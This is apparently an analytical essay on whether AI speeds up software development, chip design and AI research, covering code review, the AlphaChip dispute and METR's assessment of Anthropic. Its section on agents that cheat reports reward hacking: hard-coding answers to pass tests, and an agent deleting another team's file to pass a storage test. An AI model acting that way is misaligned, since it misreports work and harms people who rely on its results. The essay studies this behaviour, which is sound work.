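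The best evidence would be a record of how releases, defects and review times change when whole companies adopt AI. METR's experiments and survey cover only individuals, so they can't rule out that developers who finish sooner just leave more changes waiting for their colleagues to review.

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build an economic model of this problem in "Some Simple Economics of AGI". According to Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, they argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, because judging takes experienced people whose time is scarce. Competition then pushes companies to use work that nobody has properly checked, so the economy's output surges but its quality doesn't keep pace.

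Suppose a code change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from five hours to two, and review grows from a fifth of the work to half. The same staff can then finish 2.5 times as many changes, as long as they can divide their time freely between writing and reviewing.

If the reviewer instead needs two hours, because AI wrote the code and no colleague can explain it, each change takes three hours and the speedup falls to 1.7. If the reviewer also rejects every second change and the team has to start again, each merged change takes six hours, one more than before AI. The numbers are made up, but they show that AI can write code four times as fast as people and still slow a team down. Whether AI speeds a team up or slows it down depends on how long AI-written code takes to review and how often reviewers reject it, which benchmarks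 of coding speed don't measure.

The work needed to build good benchmarks supports Catalini and colleagues' argument. OpenAI needed more than 800 individual reviews to find out which of 138 sets of tests were flawed. FrontierCode's maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours turning their judgement into checks for 150 tasks. Once those checks exist, though, a computer can grade thousands of attempts for little money. Mathematics is a more extreme case, because Lean can check even an enormous proof within days. Deciding what a good result would be still takes a lot of work, even when checking for one can take very little.

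Reusing earlier decisions helps ordinary software development less than it helps benchmarks, because the next customer's request is different and needs a new decision. A company can reuse its rules on style, security and which files an agent may touch, but it still has to decide whether this particular customer should be able to cancel an order after it ships.

Some companies use a second AI to review the code. Murray reports that the researchers call this a "tempting shortcut", because two systems with the same assumptions may make the same mistakes. For example, if both interpret "letter" as "Latin letter", neither will detect the false Maria. The objection is weaker when the reviewer runs its own tests or has a maintainer's list of blockers, because it then has information the first AI lacked.

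Catalini also warns of a "missing junior loop". People learn to review code by writing it for years, often starting with the simple tasks that AI now does. The paper cites research that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16 percent. Today's reviewers learned before AI, and the decline doesn't show that companies already lack reviewers. But if it continues, review could become more expensive in ten years even as the work around it gets cheaper.

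### Agents that cheat on their tests

Tests become less reliable when the programmer tries to pass them by any means. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For instance, an agent could pass all four username tests by writing a function that recognises only those four names. Efroni notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting such tricks. The paper plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

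In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same tests.

| Model | Runs with cheating, in percent |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
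| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which would have passed a test that only measured free space.

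These rates come from scenarios that give agents an opportunity to cheat, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat in ordinary programming. They are also imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same average as Fable 5.2, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Still, the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be due to chance. A company that relies on tests alone takes a much larger risk with some models than with others, and a good coding score may not reveal that risk.

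Tests are weakest when agents know that passing them is all that counts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Fewer cheated after seeing a rejection by an AI reviewer, but 34 percent still did.

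Rejecting a bad change in code review may not be enough if other agents can still read it. Companies can hide rejected work from agents or keep some tests secret. Both measures have drawbacks, because agents also learn legitimate lessons from rejected work, and programmers can't use a hidden test's error messages to find bugs.

### Does real use set a speed limit?

Some faults appear only when people use a program. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is an April 2025 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan about how much this slows AI itself. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI systems have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. Developers have to wait for that experience to accumulate, and customers may not want to suffer the early mistakes. This limits progress most where errors are expensive, as when an agent books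 the wrong flight, and less for tasks like summarising research, where a poor result wastes a few minutes.

We can roughly estimate how long software must be in use before a rare fault appears. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. A company then needs about three million uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A website with ten million uses a day gets there in about seven hours, while a hospital program with a thousand uses a day needs more than eight years. Faster coding doesn't shorten either wait. Narayanan's limit is therefore weak for products with huge numbers of users and errors that do little harm, but strong for specialised products where errors can hurt someone.

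Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replies that AI may need much less real experience than this suggests. Companies can train models on games, code and simulations, where practice is easy to get, and use the models heavily in-house. If the skills carry over, a model might need 10,000 examples of real legal or engineering work instead of ten million. Cotra thinks two abilities matter most: noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. Once AI reaches human level in both, reliability might improve quickly instead of one rare case at a time.

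The flaw in computers' start-up software supports part of Cotra's reply. Nobody had fixed it in eighteen years of use, and AI models found it without waiting for more users. An AI that reads code closely, or simulates millions of uses, can find some faults before release that would otherwise take years to appear, but only if it recognises them as faults. Whether nurses will misread a new screen at the end of a night shift depends on facts about nurses that may not be in the code or in any simulation.

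Narayanan agrees that good transfer from simulated to real tasks would count against the speed limit, and would be convinced by a real-world skill that a company had developed mostly in a laboratory. Coding agents can't settle the question, because their makers train them on simulated tasks but can also learn from the millions of real changes the agents write. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code alone wrote about 4 percent of the changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. A fairer test would be a field where companies can simulate the work but have few customers to learn from.

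## Chip layout: digital design before a physical factory

A web company can fix a programming mistake minutes after users find it. Software can work around some mistakes in a chip, but the rest require a new version of the chip, which takes months to make. Chip companies therefore use computers to try to find every mistake before sending a design to the factory.

### From an idea to a working chip

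A chip begins with its architecture. People decide what it should do, how fast it should be, how much power it may use and what its main parts are. Engineers then describe its logic in a language such as Verilog. This fragment describes a counter:

```
always @(posedge clock)
    if (reset)
        count <= 0;
    else
        count <= count + 1;
```

The count goes up by one at every clock tick, unless a reset signal sets it to zero. A program turns such descriptions into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and memories and the connections between them.

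Verification checks whether the logic meets the specification. Engineers can't simulate every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years. Engineers therefore choose which cases to test and measure coverage, which is the share of the code and of a list of important situations that the tests reach. For some parts of the design, they can prove that the logic is correct for all inputs, as with the username function in software.

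Placement then gives every component a position, and routing draws the wires between them. After the final checks, the company sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

| Stage | What happens | Is it a computation? | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | People choose the chip's purpose and main parts | Partly: simulators compare options | Part of the 18 to 24 months before tape-out |
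| Logic description | Engineers or AI agents write the code | Yes | Part of the same period |
| Verification | Simulations and proofs look for faults in the logic | Yes, but people write the specification | About half of project time |
| Placement and routing | Programs and engineers arrange components and wires | Yes | Weeks to months, with up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout |
| Final checks | Programs check timing, power and the factory's rules | Yes | Part of the design period |
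| Manufacture | The factory builds up the chip layer by layer | No | Months |
| Testing | Engineers run the finished chip and measure it | No | Weeks or more |

The 18-to-24-month figure comes from Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of AI in chip design, and the share for verification comes from Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Few public figures exist for the cost of individual stages. Huxiu puts the industry's spending on design staff at more than $80 billion a year, and ifeng's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) reports that one design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

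### Placement as an optimisation problem

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core, and lay out each one separately. A block contains up to a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memories, and up to millions of small logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement is the problem of deciding where to put the macros. The number of ways to arrange 1,000 items in 1,000 positions has more than 2,500 digits, so no program can try them all.

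It also takes too long to complete the layout for every arrangement and measure the result. Placement programs therefore use a proxy cost, a quick estimate in which lower is better:

proxy cost = wire length + λ · congestion + γ · density

Congestion measures how many wires need the same space, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ are weights the designers choose. The program estimates a wire's length by drawing the smallest rectangle around the points the wire connects and adding the rectangle's width and height. A wire that joins points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) has an estimated length of 3 + 4 = 7.

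In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to place macros. Google later named the method AlphaChip. The network receives the netlist, the positions chosen so far and the next macro to place. It assigns each grid cell a probability, with zero for cells where the macro wouldn't fit, and the program uses these probabilities to pick a cell. This repeats until every macro has a position. A simpler method, which treats connections as springs that pull components together, then places the standard cells in clusters.

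The network receives a reward only at this point, equal to the negative of the proxy cost, and then starts again on an empty grid. Training can also begin on other blocks before the one the network has to place. This pre-training took 48 hours on 20 blocks, and the network then needed up to six hours for each new block.

### Why a good proxy cost can mean a slow chip

A chip's clock can't tick faster than its slowest signal allows, but the proxy cost adds up the lengths of all the wires. Suppose one layout has three connections of lengths 1, 1 and 10, and another has three of length 5. The first gets the better score because it has less wire, 12 against 15. But if all three signals have to arrive before the next tick, the second may allow a much faster clock, because its longest wire is half as long.

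The final result also depends on decisions made after the macros are placed. Routing programs send some wires on detours, and wires that run side by side can disturb each other's signals. Timing depends on which wires are affected, which nobody knows during macro placement. Power and area are easier to predict because they are sums over the whole block, so a single wire hardly changes them.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), chip design researchers at the University of California, San Diego, measured how well the proxy cost predicts the quality of a finished layout. In the latest version of their study, they completed 30 AlphaChip layouts of a small processor called Ariane with a commercial program, then compared the layouts' rankings by proxy cost with their rankings on the final measurements. Their correlations imply that, of any two layouts, the one with the better proxy cost also had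 less wire about 70 percent of the time and used less power about 66 percent of the time. For the delay of the slowest signal, the rankings agreed about 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

All 30 layouts had fairly good proxy costs, and the correlation might be stronger if the sample included bad ones. AlphaChip's developers raised this objection to an earlier version of the test. But a company chooses between good layouts, so the correlation among good layouts is the relevant one.

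### The AlphaChip dispute

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that their method, AlphaChip, produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human designers in all key metrics, in under six hours instead of months. They compared it with Google's engineers and RePlAce, an academic placement program, on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A commercial program completed each layout and measured it. AlphaChip's layouts had the smallest delay on the slowest signal in all five blocks, but their total delay across all late signals was worse than the engineers' in three. Outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison because the blocks are Google's property.

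A second group at Google then tested AlphaChip against simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and makes many small random changes. It keeps the improvements, and to avoid getting stuck it also accepts some changes for the worse, but less often as it goes on. The group found that a well-built version of annealing beat AlphaChip, but Google declined to publish the group's paper after an internal committee decided that the data did not support its conclusions.

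In 2023 Cheng and colleagues published the first outside test of AlphaChip. They used Google's public code, rebuilt the missing parts and ran the system on three processor designs that anyone can download. Simulated annealing, human experts and a program from Cadence, a large maker of chip design software, all did better.

*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) combined the two critical studies and added objections to the original paper. Igor Markov argues that the six hours leave out pre-training. He also argues that the better timing could be luck, because five blocks are too few for measurements that vary widely from run to run, and the proxy cost doesn't include timing. He considers it crude to place macros one by one on a coarse grid, because other methods can move a component again later.

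Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the 2023 test did not test their method. They say it used no pre-training, which they compare to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. It also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. They add that it stopped training too early and used designs for older manufacturing processes. They also describe a blind comparison in 2020 in which Google's engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The commercial programs' licences forbid publishing the details.

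Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean are defending their own paper. They say Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google study and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he disclosed neither in the article.

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note that the paper's performance claims were in question. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the original team. Goldie and colleagues regard this as vindication, and quote a letter in which an editor told them "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov replies that the addendum adds results for only one more private block. The journal's decision is evidence against serious error in the paper, but it does not replace replication by an outside group.

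At the time of the addendum, Google also released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Cheng and colleagues used it for a second round of tests, which they published in a peer-reviewed journal in late 2025. They raised the number of collecting processes to 256, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. The table gives their results for BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, on an older 45-nanometre process.

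| Method | Proxy cost | Wire | Power | Delay of slowest signal beyond target | Time for macro placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 230 ps | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 230 ps | 11 hours |
| Cadence's program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 144 ps | 20 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | 97 ps | Under 12 hours |

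A picosecond (ps) is a trillionth of a second. The human's layout has the worst proxy cost but the best timing. At the cloud prices the researchers cite, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

AlphaChip did better on the 45-nanometre version of Ariane, where its timing nearly matched the human expert's and was clearly better than that of annealing or Cadence's program. Across all nine combinations of design and process, annealing usually produced layouts with less wire, but AlphaChip's layouts had less total delay in more than half.

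In the second round, more computing power, Google's own pre-trained network and newer manufacturing processes did not reverse the overall result on public designs. One criticism of AlphaChip is now much weaker. The 2023 test had suggested that it relied on initial positions from a commercial program, but the current version did about as well without them.

It is still unclear how good AlphaChip is on Google's own chips. Google says the designs it sent to factories included 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Markov suggests that a company may use its own method on unimportant blocks even if the method is inferior. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars. Both sides' measurements could be right, because training on last year's TPU may help AlphaChip with this year's but do little for an unrelated processor.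 Only a test by outsiders on TPU blocks would show how well it works there, and by November 2025 no outside group had published a successful reproduction.

The dispute matters less for the speed of chip development than the attention it has received suggests. Cadence's program placed BlackParrot's macros in 20 minutes, and even the slowest method needed less than three days. The months that Mirhoseini and colleagues describe come from repeated cycles in which engineers try a layout, wait up to 72 hours for a full evaluation, and then change the layout or ask their colleagues to change the logic.

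### AI-designed chips in 2026

Newer AI tools also write and verify the logic. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists design and verification agents that Cadence and Siemens launched in February. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes a system of seven specialised agents that Synopsys plans to make generally available by the end of the year. By its own estimate, the start-up Cognichip can cut design time from months to days, according to *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* (Tom's Hardware).

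The most complete example is Redwood, an AI accelerator from the start-up Architect Labs. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system wrote all the logic, tests, proofs and on-chip software in under two weeks. ifeng reports that in every part of the design, the tests covered more than 95 percent of the code and of the listed situations. When the specification changes, the system can produce and verify new hardware within 48 hours, excluding runs on the whole chip, which have to wait for the commercial design software.

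Redwood currently runs language models on an FPGA, a standard chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. This tests the logic but not the speed or power use of a custom chip, which depend on a layout and a factory process that the FPGA doesn't use. The company's figure of 3.4 times the performance per watt of a comparable Nvidia product is therefore a projection for a chip that nobody has made. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, likewise calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

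Frostbite, a processor designed by AI agents, has also not been tested as a physical chip. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 test programs without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83 times. That is still a large advantage, but the difference shows how much the choice of test programs can raise a headline figure.

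AI has done part of the design work on chips that have gone to a factory. Google's data centres run on TPUs with AlphaChip layouts, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. According to Huxiu, OpenAI and Broadcom taped out their Jalapeño chip after about nine months, about half the usual time or less. It is unclear how much AI contributed to this speed, because an experienced partner and a narrow purpose also shorten a project. The designs that AI produced almost entirely, Redwood and Frostbite, have not yet been manufactured.

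### Why most chips need more than one attempt

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey chip engineers every two years. In 2026, only 5 percent of those who work on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. In 2024 it was 14.4 percent, which *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, also from Siemens, describes as the lowest figure in more than twenty years. Most projects were also behind schedule.

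With 320 custom-chip engineers in the sample, 5 percent is about 16 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the two surveys recruited people in the same way, which makes the fall more credible. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design, so the average chip may do better. Siemens also sells verification software and benefits if companies worry about these results.

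The fall came while AI was spreading. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8 percent of participants use AI in verification beyond trials, mainly to find the causes of faults and to write tests. Only 9 percent use it throughout the process. But the chips have changed too. They contain more processors, depend more on software and have to meet more safety and security requirements, so the fall doesn't show that AI makes verification worse or that it doesn't help. Siemens warns against attributing the fall to a single cause.

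Still, the survey is a reason for caution about AI that writes logic quickly. If writing the logic takes days instead of months, verification becomes an even larger share of the work. Tests that cover 95 percent of the code don't find 95 percent of the faults, because a test can run a line without checking its result. Many failures also now come from interactions between hardware, software and power management that test plans may omit.

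### How much time faster layout saves

Suppose a chip takes 78 weeks to design and another 26 weeks to manufacture and test. For six of the design weeks, all other work has to wait for layout. The 78 weeks match the lower end of the usual design period, and the other numbers are assumptions. Cutting layout from six weeks to six hours would shorten the whole cycle from 104 weeks to about 98, or by about 6 percent.

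The table also shows what happens if the whole design phase gets faster, and if the first version has a fault that requires a second round of manufacture and testing. It leaves out the time to find and correct the fault.

| Change | First version works | Second version needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 weeks | 130 weeks |
| Layout takes six hours | 98 weeks (speedup 1.06) | 124 weeks (1.05) |
| All design takes nine months | 65 weeks (1.6) | 91 weeks (1.4) |
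| All design is instant | 26 weeks (4) | 52 weeks (2.5) |

Amdahl's law limits this project's speedup to four times unless manufacture and testing also get faster, and a single fault lowers that limit to 2.5 times. Avoiding the second version saves 26 weeks, more than four times as much as making layout almost instant. AI that finds faults before tape-out therefore saves more time than AI that draws layouts.

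### What more attempts can gain

Faster design can produce a better chip even if the chip arrives at nearly the same time. Cheng and colleagues ran their annealing program ten times on the 7-nanometre version of Ariane, changing only the seed for its random choices. Power varied by less than 1 percent, but the slowest signal missed its 900-picosecond target by 70 to 133 picoseconds, with an average of about 105. A team that picked the best of the ten layouts could run the clock about 3.6 percent faster than with an average one, without changing the logic. Each run took about 11 hours, and all ten could run at once.

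The team would have to complete and measure all ten layouts to know which one to pick, because the run with the best proxy cost missed the target by 109 picoseconds, slightly worse than the average. Six weeks allows 14 full 72-hour evaluations in sequence, or 140 if the company has the computers and software licences to run ten at a time. At that point, evaluating layouts limits the search far more than generating them does.

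Larger gains may come from improving the architecture. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that it used to take months to find out how well a proposed architecture would perform once laid out, so companies could compare very few. With quick layouts, architects could find out early that a larger memory, for example, would require long wires in the rest of the block, and try a smaller one. As with AlphaEvolve's improvements, a gain of a few percent is worth most to companies operating at very large scale.

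A shorter design phase also lets a company decide later what to build. Most AI programs run on chips whose designers had to guess, years in advance, what those programs would need. If designing a chip takes nine months instead of 18 and its due date stays the same, its architects can watch how AI models develop for nine more months before they commit.

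## AI research: digital experiments that need scarce computing power

The AI models that chip architects have to anticipate don't need to be manufactured. A new model is a file of numbers, and a company can use it as soon as training and testing finish. But every experiment used to develop it needs chips, and AI companies never have as many as their researchers could use. When one team runs a large experiment, other teams have to postpone theirs.

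### From an idea to a new model

A language model learns by predicting text. In pretraining, usually the largest part of its training, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual score is the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the token that really came next)

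If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If it always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69, so lower is better. Researchers measure the loss on held-out text, which the model has not seen in training, so that it can't do well by memorising.

Suppose a researcher suspects that repetitive web pages make poor training data. The researcher or an AI agent writes a filter that removes them, trains one small model on the filtered pages and another on the original ones, and compares their losses on the same held-out text. If the filter helps, the team tries it on larger models. If it still helps, the company uses it in its next big training run, along with many other changes. Engineers then train the new model further on tasks such as coding and test it on benchmarks.

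A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 10²⁰ calculations. Training a model with a hundred times as many of both uses compute that could have gone to 10,000 of these smaller runs. Testing on small models therefore saves a lot of compute, but it misses ideas that work only in large ones.

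Even modest questions can be expensive. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, of whether better data or better model designs explain more of the progress in pretraining since 2019. The chips cost somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000. (The answer was data.)

### Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

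Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, and compute is no use without ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to combine the two:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour by people or AI systems, and C is the compute for experiments. Software progress means finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. In this formula the elasticity of substitution is one, so enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. In Jones's model of research, with θ = −1, some shortages are too large for any amount of extra labour to make up. The table compares Greenblatt's formula with a harmonic mean that uses the same weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. It shows how much faster one company's software would improve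 if the company had more labour but no more compute.

| Research labour | Speedup in Greenblatt's formula | Speedup with a harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times as much | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times as much | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 |

The two columns hardly differ when research labour doubles, but they differ a lot once AI multiplies it by ten or more. A company that only hires more people therefore learns little about which column is right.

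AI agents also need chips. According to OpenAI figures that Patel cites, the tenth of its researchers who use AI most each used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026, and more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would cost $1.75 million per researcher. If the agents run on chips that could have run experiments, the company gets more labour partly by giving up compute for experiments.

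### How much research can happen at once

A company with unlimited chips would still have to wait for some results. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that experiments consist partly of calculations that have to follow one another. For example, a training run might have 100,000 steps of one second each, with each step starting from the parameters that the last one produced, so the run would take about 28 hours. Once the company has spread every step over as many chips as it can use, more chips let it do more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Ten such runs would take almost twelve days if each depended on the result of the last.

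The company also cannot avoid the wait by trying every possible version of a model at once and keeping the best one. Phil Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, even if each parameter could take only two values.

Coordination is a separate limit. If 100 teams each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they will cover only about 63 of them, because some teams will pick the same idea. With 200 teams the number rises to about 87, so doubling the teams increases the number of ideas tested by only about 37 percent. A manager who assigned the ideas could cover all 100 with 100 teams, but real research has no list of equally promising ideas to assign, and the best idea to try next often depends on what other teams have just found.

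Trammell therefore proposes that the speedup in research is limited by either the amount of research labour and compute or the ability to divide that work and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. Economists usually leave out the second limit and assume that doubling the number of researchers always raises the rate of progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join the team, because they have to try improvements and see what happens.

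AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with all the knowledge the others have, and it can read their code and logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that one Einstein arguing with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, but admits that hardly anyone has studied when the other limit would take over. OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof shows that a company can put about 10,000 agents to work on related problems, but not how much longer 1,000 would have taken. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much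 further the larger groups get in a fixed time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a whole AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

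METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how much the result depends on the method.

| Estimate | New rate of progress divided by the old one |
|---|---|
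| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. People who see only public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

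METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that means it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR calls this guess very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Even so, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

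Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of software progress and details of what might slow the work down. Anthropic's reason was that such information could help other AI developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't verify this finding.

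METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to put it together. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in the public version of an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The exact figure matters because a doubling due to AI is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated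 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. For the economy, whether the speedup is 1.97 or 2 matters far less than whether it is closer to 1.1 or 2.9.

### What a doubling implies about researchers and compute

If a company's models improve twice as fast, its researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026) derives this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

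Models improve because companies use more training compute and because better software gets more out of each unit of compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and total progress then doubles from two units to four. If training compute still contributes one unit, software must contribute three, which is triple its earlier rate. If software used to contribute two thirds of the total, the same reasoning gives a factor of 2.5. Cotra estimates that software progress sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's part in it.

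Software progress depends in turn on labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra uses a formula like Greenblatt's but weights the two equally, with both exponents at one half. Labour must then rise by the square of the speedup, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

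The match is less impressive than it looks, since METR has found that people greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Separate evidence points to a smaller gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026) calculates from a similar figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Research output grows less than the amount of code because code is only one input. In a formula like Greenblatt's, eight times as much code would double the output if code had an exponent of one third. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for AI-written code, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

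These figures allow a rough test of whether compute holds research back. With 12 times the labour and no extra compute, Greenblatt's formula gives a software speedup of 3.9 and the harmonic mean gives 2.0. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 lies between them. A harmonic mean with these weights can never go above 2.2, so a speedup of 2.5 would rule it out, but a speedup of 2 would not.

Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic has roughly doubled its speed by adding labour while compute grew at its usual rate, a larger gain than would be possible under the strongest bottleneck views. But compute could still become the limit a little later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the bottleneck argument.

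Tadepalli questions the assumption about compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, since labour and compute are each worth more when the other is plentiful. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. If labour and compute both grew 2.5 times, both formulas would give a speedup of exactly 2.5, so Anthropic's experience could not be used to test whether labour can replace compute. Data on how much compute Anthropic gives to experiments would settle whether the assumption about compute holds.

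### Google and OpenAI
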